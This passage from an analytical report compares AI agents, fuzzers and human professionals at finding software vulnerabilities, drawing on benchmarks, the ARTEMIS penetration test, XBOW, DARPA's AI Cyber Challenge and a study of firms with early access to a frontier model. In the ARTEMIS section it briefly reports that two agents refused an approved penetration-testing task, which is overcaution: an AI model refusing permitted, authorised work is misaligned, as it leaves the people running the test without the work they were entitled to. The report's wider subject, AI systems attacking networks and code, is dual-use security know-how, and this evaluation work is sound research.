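| Latest month of each | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The ratio of 40 overstates the AI system's advantage, because it compares a first sweep with a search that has already run for five years. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* gives a real example. Its author had been fuzzing compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, until the fuzzer took hours to find each new bug. He then had Claude agents, 50 at a time, read the code of the compiler LLVM, and they reported a bug every four minutes. If the fuzzer had slowed to one bug every two hours, the ratio would be 30. Most of that gap could exist because this was the agents' first sweep. The result still suggests that the agents could find bugs the fuzzer had missed, although these were compiler bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

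Comparing the AI system's 40 bugs with the fuzzer's lifetime total of 200 may instead understate the AI system's result. The fuzzer found the easier bugs first over its five years, so the 40 may be much harder to find than the average of the 200. The 629 Anthropic findings that maintainers had patched by November 2026 are less than 5% of OSS-Fuzz's 13,000 vulnerabilities, but OSS-Fuzz took about nine years to find those, an average of 120 a month. If Anthropic's scan began in April, its patched findings averaged about 90 a month, in code that people and fuzzers had often searched before.

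Comparing first sweeps is fairer, but only if both tools start from the same code. In the example, the AI system began after developers had fixed 200 bugs. An evaluator could instead run both on a version from before the project adopted fuzzing, or on a new project that neither has searched.

For a project that already fuzzes its code, it is more useful to compare marginal costs, meaning the cost of finding one more bug. Suppose that in the latest month the AI system cost $8,000 and found four bugs, while the fuzzer cost $500 and found one. The fuzzer is the cheaper source of the next bug, at $500 rather than $2,000. However, doubling the fuzzer's budget would not double its finds, so the AI system might still be the cheaper way to find four bugs.

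Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* separates the one-time cost of setting up fuzzing from the cost of each round and the cost of handling each bug. Only the last two belong in a marginal cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that reports on AI searches state the number of runs, the cost of failed runs and the maintainers' review time. Failed runs should be counted because a fuzzer's cost also includes the inputs that didn't cause a crash.

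### AI agents and fuzzers on the same targets

The most direct comparison is the Open Source Security Foundation's *CRSBench Results*, which covers 304 vulnerabilities in 117 test cases. One arm ran each project's own fuzzer, and another ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.6 model and basic instructions. Each task had three trials, each limited to eight hours and $30 of model use.

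The fuzzer found 80 of the benchmark's 304 vulnerabilities, and the agent found 74 of those 80, so running the fuzzer as well as the agent would have added only six. OpenSSF reports that the two largely agreed on the easy bugs and diverged on the rest. Since the agent missed only six of the fuzzer's bugs, most of the divergence must come from bugs that only the agent found.

However, the agent had a larger budget than the fuzzer within the same time limit, because it could spend up to $30 on model use on top of computing time. A stricter test would give the fuzzer another $30 of machine time, though Böhme and Falk's results suggest that this would add few vulnerabilities. Eight hours is also short for a fuzzer. Ding and Le Goues suggest five days as a fair time limit, because shorter runs favour certain kinds of bug. For example, OSS-Fuzz took a median of 32 days to detect bugs that make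 a program hang.

*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) compared how much of the code in seven libraries an AI system that writes tests and OSS-Fuzz could each run in three hours. The AI system covered 1.7% to 34.5% more lines in five of them. OSS-Fuzz covered more in the other two, the database SQLite and the image library libpng, which contain many branches for handling malformed input. These results help show where each method is strong, but a test can run a line of code without finding a flaw in it.

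Other evidence comes from systems that combine fuzzing with language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its entry in the AI Cyber Challenge final, attributes 56.8% of verified finds to traditional methods, 6.8% to selective use of language models and 5.9% to a component built fully around them. The paper credits each find to the component that produced the final proof. It says that the figures do not fully capture what the other parts contributed, so they don't establish that fuzzing contributed the most.

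Later agents did much better on the same contest's vulnerabilities. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports results on 40 of them. Its own system, which combines agents with fuzzers, found 36, and Team Atlanta's winning entry had found 29. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, came close to the winning entry with 26, but it had the advantage of coming later, and its training data may have included some of the flaws.

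Many AI benchmarks don't run a fuzzer for comparison. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) gave models 77 fuzz targets with known bugs and asked them to write inputs that crash the program. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 60. Sheng and colleagues stopped the models from fuzzing the targets directly, because the score would then reflect how long a model could fuzz rather than how well it understood the code. That rule is sensible for measuring understanding, but the targets are ready-made for a fuzzer, and running one on all 77 for the same cost would have shown how many of the 60 needed a model.

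Even with an equal budget, the cost per bug can also depend on how the AI system is set up. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) had agents look for bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, using descriptions of past bugs as hints. With the same model, a high-effort setting and about $1,000 each, a single agent found eight bugs and a four-stage team of agents found three. Without the hints, a version of the four-stage team found one. The cost per bug ranged from $124 to about $1,000. These are single runs with small counts, so the ranking could change.

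Park and Yun's longer search of V8 found 37 new bugs and three that others had already reported. It found the new bugs even though Google had fuzzed Chrome on a very large scale for years and had also searched V8 with its AI system, Big Sleep. In one case, Park and Yun's system used a flaw that Big Sleep had found in one of V8's compilers as a hint to find a similar flaw in another compiler.

### What another AI sweep finds

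The discovery curves of AI searches can flatten like those of fuzzing. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each model could write up to three million tokens (small pieces of text) per component, and a bug counted only if its proof crashed a fresh copy of Windows. The table shows results for three of the models. The last column assumes that each million tokens cost the same.

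| Model | New bugs, first million tokens | Second million | Third million | Average cost per bug | Cost per bug in the third million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | $37 | $33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | $165 | $1,370 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | $11 | $35 |

Grok's bugs cost $165 each on average, but the last one cost more than eight times as much. A project deciding whether to keep paying for the search needs the figures in the last column. GPT-6 Sol's returns did not decline this way, so it would take a longer run to see where its curve flattens. Kim and colleagues ran each model only once per component in this comparison, and three components that read disk images supplied 75% of the bugs, so one productive stretch in a single component could have shaped the curve. The study did not run a fuzzer for comparison.

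Rerunning an AI scan from scratch also turns up new findings, because a language model's output is partly random. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical AI scans of Pillow, a Python image library. Each scan reported 125 to 147 suspected bugs. Together they reported 243 different ones, of which only 56 appeared in all ten scans.

| Number of scans | Distinct findings (average) |
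|---|---|
| 1 | 134 |
| 2 | 166 |
| 3 | 184 |
| 5 | 208 |
| 10 | 243 |

Going from one scan to two added 32 findings, and going from five to ten added 35. This matches the pattern Böhme and Falk found for fuzzers, where each doubling of effort adds about the same number. The paper warns that more findings may not mean proportionally more real vulnerabilities, and false alarms may be especially likely to appear only once.

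*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), a study by Snyk, which sells a code-scanning tool, supports that suspicion. The researchers ran each AI scan of JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 findings from Claude that Snyk's tool had also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings from all models that Snyk's tool had not reported, 80 appeared only once. By the same reasoning as the Good–Turing estimate, a sixth round of scans should produce up to about 80 ÷ 5 = 16 more of these unmatched findings. Some of the findings that Snyk's tool did not report could be real flaws that it missed.

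Models also find real vulnerabilities in some runs and miss them in others. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models on flaws that already had CVE records, giving each four identical attempts. In 62% of the cases where a model found the flaw at all, it missed it in at least one attempt. Park and Yun saw the same on V8. They took the searches that had found 21 bugs and repeated each search five times. Their most reliable set-up found 15 of the bugs again at least once, but it succeeded in only 32 of the 105 attempts.

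A single AI sweep is therefore a poor measure of what a model can find, and a second sweep that finds little is weak evidence that the code is clean. Changing the model can also reveal more flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, 24 configurations each scanned the same code twice and together found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best configuration found 160, so a team using only that one would have missed more than a third of them.

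## Controlled comparisons of people and AI on the same code

To compare people and AI systems on the same code, evaluators can run a controlled test. They give both the same target, time and access, and record what each found and missed. Repeated AI scans can't provide this comparison, because they only show how much one run misses that the system's other runs find.

Evaluators can score a search by its precision or its recall:

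precision = valid reports ÷ all reports

recall = flaws found ÷ flaws present

Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems by precision, because a maintainer can check any report, whereas nobody knows which flaws the systems missed in real software. To measure recall, evaluators need software whose flaws they already know. They can plant flaws themselves or use an old version of a program with flaws that developers have since fixed.

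### How much people differ

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The human score in such a test therefore depends on which people the evaluators hire and how readily those people report things they are unsure of. If the evaluators hire only two or three reviewers, an AI system could look much better or worse against them than it would against people in general.

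Bug bounties involve far more people, but not under controlled conditions. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) found that over three years Google paid about $580,000 in 501 Chrome rewards (roughly $1,160 per valid find) and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 Firefox rewards (roughly $3,000 per valid find). According to SecurityWeek, they concluded that such programmes can be two to hundreds of times as cost-effective as hiring experts.

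Those prices cover only successful searches. Bounty hunters bear the cost of days when they find nothing, whereas a company running an AI system pays for every run. Comparing the system's total bill with a bounty therefore overstates its relative cost, and comparing only the cost of its successful runs with a salary understates it.

The number of bugs each person finds also varies widely. Most people who received a Chrome or Firefox reward received only one. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that the share of researchers with more than *x* finds in a programme fell roughly as 1/*x*^1.63, so raising *x* tenfold cuts the share by a factor of about 43. The average for such a group depends heavily on whether a few prolific people took part.

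People also find bugs fastest soon after they start looking. In the bug bounty programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, the rate of finds fell as about 1/*t*^0.4 after launch, so after ten weeks it was around 40% of the rate after one week. Each new programme also drew researchers away from the existing ones, which received about one report fewer that month. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how long anyone spent searching, so their results cannot be used to calculate finds per hour.

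### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) recorded time and cost. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for ways into a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Some of the weaknesses were default passwords or outdated software, so the results are only indirect evidence about finding new flaws in source code.

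The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. It has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other agents, and a component that checks findings before submission. They ran it once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | Professionals | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10 people | One run of each version |
| Time | Up to 10 hours of work within four days | 16 hours, of which the first 10 counted |
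| Parallel work | None | 2.8 agents at once on average, 8 at most |
| Access | Linux virtual machine and a student-level account | The same virtual machine |
| Interface | Command line and graphical programs | Command line only |
| Cost | $2,000 each | $291 with GPT-5, $944 with the mixture |
| Supervision | Recorded screens | A researcher watching throughout, able to stop it |

The comparison covered ten hours of work by ARTEMIS and by each person, but ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.8 agents at once, for a total of about 28 agent-hours. The person who placed first also had extra time, having done a good deal of reconnaissance before receiving the virtual machine. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, which made the task easier than a real attack.

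| | Reports | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, average | 7.1 | 6.9 | 97% |
| Professionals, range | 3–13 | 3–13 | 75–100% |
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% |

Lin and colleagues ranked the people and AI systems by a score that adds points for severity and technical difficulty. The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It came third by number of valid finds, behind two people with 13 each. The GPT-5 version finished ahead of five people, one of them by 53.2 points to 53.0. With ten people and a single run of each version, these rankings could easily change if the study were repeated, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small for useful statistical tests.

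The software around the model mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 outscored five professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside OpenAI's Codex and none inside an agent called CyAgent. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, so a test of only those two would have found no vulnerabilities.

What each side missed is more informative than the ranking. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the page's graphical interface, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional missed. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers could not open its page, and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could skip the security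 check.

Together the professionals made 69 valid reports covering 49 different vulnerabilities. Most of these had only one or two finders, and the two most productive people each found 27% of the total. An AI system can therefore outperform most individuals and still find far fewer vulnerabilities than a team. Whether one person or ten is the right baseline depends on whom the AI system would replace or assist.

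All the models date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The test also couldn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the network contained.

### XBOW's place on a leaderboard

XBOW, a company that sells an AI penetration tester of the same name, entered it in bug bounties on HackerOne alongside thousands of human researchers. It ranked first in the US and then, according to XBOW (2025), first worldwide that August. The companies whose systems it tested judged its reports, and their judgments are better evidence than a vendor's own assessment.

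XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the results for nearly 1,060 reports. The categories in its breakdown add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (mostly acknowledged but not resolved) | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The share of valid reports depends on how we count these categories. Companies accepted 433 reports, which is 49% of the 886 they had decided. Counting duplicates as real flaws raises the share to 72%, while counting undecided reports as failures instead lowers it to 41%. All of these figures contradict XBOW's statement that programme owners confirmed "every submission" as a real issue. However, some reports marked informative may describe real flaws, because certain programmes exclude whole types of vulnerability.

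XBOW also reported severity ratings for the previous 90 days, including 54 critical and 242 high. The ratings cover 885 reports, more than twice the number that companies had accepted over the whole campaign. Some of those reports must therefore have been duplicates, rejected or still under review, so the 54 is not a count of confirmed critical flaws.

The duplicates are evidence of rediscovery. If they and the accepted reports all described real flaws, someone had already reported 32% of the flaws XBOW found. This is well above the 12.7% rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues found for browsers, Android and OpenSSL. The difference may be because many bounty hunters test the same websites for the same common mistakes. Some of the duplicates may also repeat XBOW's own earlier reports.

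The leaderboard does not control for effort or permissions. XBOW could scan thousands of web applications at once and used a scoring system to choose promising targets. Its staff helped interpret the programmes' rules and reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The 49% therefore reflects the work of both XBOW and its human reviewers, whose hours the company did not publish. One programme removed XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners.

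XBOW's first-place ranking shows that it could produce many reports that companies accepted. Comparing its finds per hour or per dollar with those of the people it overtook would require its computing bill and staff time, and the same figures for them.

### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

For the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers planted flaws in open-source projects, so the share that AI systems found could be measured. In the 2025 final, seven systems searched the projects for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%.

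Even when the total number of bugs is known, it can be revised later. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* reported that 54 out of 70 were found, or 77%. The organisers later corrected the total to 63, which raised the success rate by nine percentage points although the number found stayed the same.

The 86% is the combined result of seven systems. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the contest's records to give the number of distinct, valid proofs for each team. Team Atlanta's system had the most, with 43, so the best single system found at most 68% of the planted flaws. The other teams had between 1 and 41. The professionals in the ARTEMIS test also found more as a group than the best of them found alone.

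The organisers also narrowed the search for 30 of the 63 flaws by placing them in marked sets of code changes and telling the systems to examine those changes. The sets with planted flaws ranged from 163 to 1,407 changed lines, whereas the projects had up to 4.9 million lines. This task resembles reviewing a colleague's latest work, and a system that does it well may not find the same share of flaws when searching a whole project.

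Some misses had little to do with recognising flaws. The systems that finished second and third stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Other systems discarded valid proofs because they tested each one only once and the flaw appeared on the second run. These misses count as failures for a buyer who wants to leave a system running unattended, but not for judging whether a model can find such flaws. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws when Zhang and colleagues ran it under laboratory conditions, so many were not especially hard to find.

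The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on past ones, so that the models could not have seen them in training. This may make the test less realistic. A few of the flaws were artificial backdoors labelled with the word "flag". Anyone who plants flaws also chooses how difficult they are, which determines much of the score.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. These are better evidence than the planted flaws that the systems could find unknown vulnerabilities, but they cannot be used to measure recall, because nobody knows how many unplanted flaws the projects contain.

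No people competed, so the contest provides no human baseline. DARPA could create one now by giving professionals who have not read the published solutions a fixed number of hours on some of the same projects.

### Reproducing a flaw is not finding it

Reusing historical flaws takes less work than planting new ones, and the flaws are real. *CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 of them from 188 software projects. In its main task, an AI agent receives the vulnerable code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. In 2025 the best combinations of agent and model succeeded about 20% of the time.

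The description removes much of the work of discovery. We can divide that work into steps:

chance of a confirmed find = chance of examining the right code × chance of recognising the flaw there × chance of proving it

Suppose the three chances are 30%, 50% and 80%. The agent then finds and proves 12% of flaws on its own, but proves 80% when a description supplies the first two steps. Treating 80% as its discovery rate would overestimate the agent almost sevenfold.

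Lin and colleagues tested something similar with ARTEMIS. They chose four vulnerabilities that people had found and the agent had missed, then gave its GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each attempt. According to their results table, it found three of the four with the most detailed hints and one when told only which machine to examine. Their text describes one of the four differently, which would make the contrast stronger. ARTEMIS found each flaw with at least one level of hint, so it could exploit all four, but it often failed to identify them unaided. They made only one attempt at each level, so the exact numbers could easily change.

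*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a harder benchmark in which the agent has to find the flaw itself, prove it and then write a fix. It has 920 historical flaws from 139 projects. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code, so choosing where to look is a large part of the task. The agents tested were good at writing fixes but still had difficulty finding and proving the flaws.

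All 920 flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer had already found every one. A perfect score would not show that an agent can find what fuzzers miss. The researchers also excluded flaws with unclear fixes, crashes they could not reproduce and projects without suitable tests. The median fix changed only seven lines in one file. The remaining flaws may be easier to find than those in real software generally.

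A replayed project can also contain flaws that nobody knew about when the evaluators chose it. Work with *CyberGym* led to the discovery of 34 such flaws. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance whether an agent gets credit for any real flaw or only for listed flaws. If they credit any real flaw but divide by the number of listed ones, the result no longer measures recall.

### Contamination by published fixes

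When developers fix a flaw in an open-source project, they publish the changed lines, usually with a message about them and sometimes with an advisory and a test. A model trained on this material may recall the flaw instead of discovering it, and an agent with internet access could look it up. *ATLANTIS* reports that the AI Cyber Challenge prevented such lookups by cutting its systems off from the internet, except for approved AI models and the resources needed to build the systems.

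Researchers usually guard against a model recalling known fixes by testing it on flaws whose fixes appeared after its training data ends. Zhang and colleagues did this when they measured how many of the contest's flaws a simple AI agent could fix. They used a Claude model whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final.

A lower score on recent flaws does not prove that a model memorized the older ones, because the recent flaws may be harder. Testing an older model too can help distinguish these explanations. In this invented example, each group contains 100 flaws.

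| | Older model, data to 2023 | Newer model, data to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed in 2024 | 20 found | 60 found |
| Flaws fixed in 2026 | 20 found | 40 found |

The older model could not have seen any of the fixes and did equally well on both groups, so the groups are probably about equally hard. The newer model's extra 20 finds among the 2024 flaws are therefore probably due to memory of the fixes. On the clean group, it found twice as many flaws as the older model, not three times.

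Each new model has later training data, so fewer flaws remain that it could not have already seen. *CyberGym-E2E* partly addresses this by largely automating task preparation, which has expanded the benchmark from 615 flaws to 920. Evaluators can keep adding recent flaws this way and report the score on those separately.

Prior knowledge can contaminate the results for people as well as for AI. A professional who follows a project's security announcements may remember a fix, and a developer who wrote the code has an advantage over outsiders. In a fair test, researchers would ask the human participants what they had already read about the target and exclude the flaws they recognised.

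### What a validated find costs

The table lists published costs, including two recent results from AI searches of the Windows kernel and Chrome's V8 engine. Those two results count newly found bugs, some of which may not be vulnerabilities.

| Search | What the money covers | Cost per valid find |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome bounties, before 2013 | Rewards only | $1,160 |
| Firefox bounties, before 2013 | Rewards only | $3,000 |
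| Ten professionals, 2025 | Flat fees | $290 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5, 2025 | Model use | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with several models, 2025 | Model use | $66 |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | Computing and model use, including patching | $1,770 |
| V8, Park and Yun, 2026 | Model use | $124 to about $1,000 |
| Windows kernel, GPT-6 Sol, Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Model use | $37 |

The ARTEMIS figures include spending for only the ten hours that counted, on the assumption that spending was even over all 16. The rows don't support a ranking of people against AI, because only the professionals and ARTEMIS searched the same target, and a weak password on a university network is much easier to find than a new flaw in a browser.

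The best-known cost figure from the AI Cyber Challenge is much lower than the one in the table. DARPA put the average cost per task at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Carney defines the $152 as the cost of any successful submission, including a patch or an assessment of someone else's report. At $152 each, the total spending of $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes, whereas Zhang and colleagues' data contain only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed. The $152 figure therefore probably counts duplicates, since one team's system sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

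The $1,770 in the table is the total cost divided by the 203 distinct, valid proofs. Several teams often proved the same flaw, so the cost for each of the 54 planted flaws found was about $6,650. Both figures count the total cost as discovery, although some of the money was spent on patches and on flaws that nobody had planted.

A fuller calculation adds human work and failed runs:

cost per valid find = (all searching, including failed runs + supervision + checking every report) ÷ valid finds

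To apply this to the ARTEMIS study, we assume that checking a report takes two hours and costs $120, at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. We also assume that watching an agent costs the same hourly rate, and that for each successful ten-hour run, another run of the same length fails and produces no reports.

| | Average professional | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | ARTEMIS, several models |
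|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or model use | $2,000 | $182 | $590 |
| Watching the agent | – | $600 | $600 |
| Failed run, with watching | – | $782 | $1,190 |
| Checking all reports | $852 | $1,320 | $1,320 |
| Total | $2,852 | $2,884 | $3,700 |
| Valid finds | 6.9 | 6 | 9 |
| Cost per valid find | $413 | $481 | $411 |

The GPT-5 version costs about a tenth as much per valid finding as the professionals when only fees and model use are counted. It costs slightly more than they do when the human work and the failed run are included, and the other version costs about the same. Human time makes up more than 85% of the GPT-5 version's total cost, so cheaper models would barely reduce that total.

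The result depends on the assumptions. If nobody had to watch the agent and checking a report took half an hour, the GPT-5 version would cost $116 per valid find, even counting the failed run, compared with $321 for a professional. The flat fee works out to $200 an hour for ten hours. If the professionals were instead paid $60 an hour and each report took two hours to check, they would cost $210 per valid find.

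## A natural experiment: firms with and without early access to a frontier model

To measure how much a model adds at a company that already employs security staff, pays outside researchers and uses other AI tools, an analyst has to estimate what the company would have disclosed without the model. A controlled test can't provide that estimate because it measures only what people and AI systems find in a few hours on one target. Project Glasswing offers an unusual chance to estimate this. Anthropic gave some large firms access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while its existing terms barred every firm controlled from China. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared the two groups.

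This is a natural experiment because Anthropic, not the researcher, decided which firms got early access, though it did not choose them at random. The 13 firms with access are the twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, plus IBM, which joined in May. All are large US companies, and many make software that other firms depend on. The 267 Chinese firms range from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers.

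### Four numbers

Difference-in-differences needs at least four numbers: a before and an after for each group. These are calculated from Mosk's averages and totals.

| Vulnerabilities disclosed per firm per month | October 2025 to March 2026 | April to September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Glasswing firms | 29.2 | 115.5 | × 3.96 |
| 267 Chinese firms | 0.59 | 0.72 | × 1.23 |

The method assumes that without Mythos, the Glasswing firms' disclosures would have grown by the same proportion as the Chinese firms', reaching 29.2 × 1.23, or about 35.8 a month. The actual figure is 3.2 times that, which estimates the rate ratio against the counterfactual baseline.

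The comparison has to be proportional because the groups differ so much in size. Subtracting the Chinese firms' absolute rise of 0.13 from the Glasswing firms' rise of 86.3 would change almost nothing. The groups can disclose at different rates, and even under different rules, as long as the proportional gap between them would have stayed constant without Mythos. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, because the Glasswing firms had Mythos in the summer of 2026 and we can't observe what they would have disclosed without it.

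### The main estimate

Mosk's equation uses every firm and every month instead of four averages:

log(1 + *N*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β* × Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

- *N*ᵢₜ is the number of vulnerabilities in firm *i*'s products published in month *t*. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined in months with none.
- *α*ᵢ is the firm's usual level.
- *δ*ₜ is whatever changed for all firms in that month.
- Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ equals 1 for a firm with access, from the month it got access, and 0 otherwise.
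- *β* is the effect of access.
- *ε*ᵢₜ is the remaining variation.

The estimate of *β* is 0.784 log points. Since e^0.784 is 2.19, firms with access disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities than the Chinese firms' growth would predict, or about 36 extra per firm per month. The 95% interval for the increase is 46% to 229%.

This ratio of 2.2 is well below the 3.2 from the four averages, mainly because the equation gives every firm equal weight. JPMorganChase, which had no vulnerabilities in the data, counts as much as Microsoft. The four averages depend mostly on the biggest firms, and Microsoft and Google accounted for about 70% of the group's rise from the pre-launch period to June to September. Mosk also fitted a Poisson model to the counts themselves, which gave a ratio of 3.1. "More than doubled" therefore fairly describes the average firm, while the group's total roughly tripled.

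Adding 1 before taking the logarithm also understates proportional growth at firms with few vulnerabilities. Doubling from one vulnerability to two adds 0.41 to the outcome, while doubling from 29 to 58 adds 0.68. Most of the Chinese firms publish very few vulnerabilities, so the main equation probably subtracts too little of their growth. The Poisson model avoids this problem.

### A false launch and a month-by-month check

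If Glasswing firms pulled ahead every year between April and September, the method would find an effect even in a year without a launch. Mosk therefore repeated the analysis on the twelve months around April 2025, as if the launch had happened then. The estimate was −0.034 (standard error 0.102), which shows no sign of an effect. This placebo test makes a seasonal pattern unlikely, but it can't rule out some other change in the spring of 2026.

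An event study estimates a separate effect for each month. Mosk measured each effect relative to two months before access, which is February 2026 for the launch partners.

| Month relative to access | Estimate (log points) |
|---|---|
| Three to six months before | −0.48 to 0.03 |
| One month before | 0.36 |
| Month of access | 0.24 |
| One month after | 0.52 |
| Later months | 0.48 to 1.06 |

The rise began a month early, but Anthropic said in its launch announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The estimates for the earlier months do not differ significantly from zero as a group (*p* = 0.19), but this is only mildly reassuring because single months are too noisy to reveal a modest trend. One of those months differs from February by 0.48, twice the estimate for the month of access. When Mosk extended the data back to January 2024 and allowed the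 Glasswing firms their own steady trend, the main estimate fell only to 0.687.

Part of the later climb probably reflects the delay between reporting a flaw and publishing it. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), published in July, lists a series of Chrome flaws that Google had reported internally between 28 and 30 May. The counts for June and July therefore include flaws found in the first two months of access.

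### What each comparison subtracts

By June, the Glasswing firms were disclosing vulnerabilities at more than four times their 2025 average rate. That figure and Mosk's estimates measure different things, because the comparisons behind them exclude different parts of the rise.

| Comparison | Months after launch | Rate ratio | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms' own 2025 average | June only | above 4 | Their earlier level |
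| Chinese firms, average firm | April to September | 2.2 | Also growth that Chinese firms shared |
| Chinese firms, total counts | April to September | 3.1 | The same, with big firms weighing more |
| Chinese firms, with a separate effect from February | April to September | 1.6 | Also any lead that Glasswing firms had gained since February |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | April and May | 1.4 | Also growth that large firms outside China shared |

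The fourth row accounts for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February to customers outside the barred countries. Chinese firms couldn't use that model either, so the main estimate might partly measure access to it. Allowing the Glasswing firms to diverge starting in February lowers the Mythos estimate to 0.486. This may overcorrect, since some partners were already using Mythos in March. In the Poisson version, the ratio for Mythos stays at 2.8.

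The last row is the most demanding comparison, because firms such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel could buy the same public US models as the Glasswing firms and publish under similar rules. Its estimate is 0.339, or 40% more disclosures, with a 95% interval from 5% fewer to 107% more. The estimate against the Chinese firms is larger, but much of the difference is probably due to the shorter window in the last row. Against the Chinese firms, the estimates for the first two months of access were 0.24 and 0.52, which average 0.38, close to 0.339. This comparison is rough because the monthly estimates use February alone as the baseline.

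Mosk's comparison stops in May because Anthropic gave roughly 150 more organisations access on 2 June without naming them.

| Firm | Group | Per month before launch | April and May | June to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Glasswing | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| Google | Glasswing | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| Apple | Glasswing | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Linux Foundation | Glasswing | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
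| Oracle | Non-Chinese comparison | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |
| Adobe | Non-Chinese comparison | 64.1 | 52.5 | 143.8 |
| Tenda | Chinese comparison | 41.5 | 49.0 | 29.8 |

Oracle's count rose by a factor of 26, far more than Microsoft's or Google's. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Patches Over 1,400 Vulnerabilities With Quarterly Security Updates* (2026) reported that AI had probably found the vast majority of the flaws in the July release. If Oracle got Mythos in June, its jump supports Mosk's result. If it used other models, a firm could evidently achieve the same increase without early access.

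Oracle also changed its schedule during the study window, adding monthly releases to its quarterly ones from May, according to Help Net Security's *Oracle rolls out monthly security patch updates*. If a hypothetical firm switched from publishing 90 flaws once a quarter to publishing 30 a month, its average of log(1 + *N*) would rise by 1.9 although its total stayed the same. One such firm among 26 would lower the estimated effect of Mythos by about 0.07.

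Some of the 26 firms in the comparison group may have had Mythos before June, which would shrink the estimated effect of access. At launch, Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations it did not name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, cites Cloudflare's experience with the model, and Cloudflare is one of the 26.

### Were the extra disclosures serious and new?

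A firm could double its count by publishing trivial flaws, so Mosk ran the same equation separately for several types of vulnerability.

| Type | Estimate | Increase relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.784 | 119% |
| High impact | 0.919 | 151% |
| Exploitable remotely without an account | 0.747 | 111% |
| Memory-safety flaws | 0.642 | 90% |
| All other types | 0.768 | 116% |
| Present in many product versions | 0.580 | 79% |

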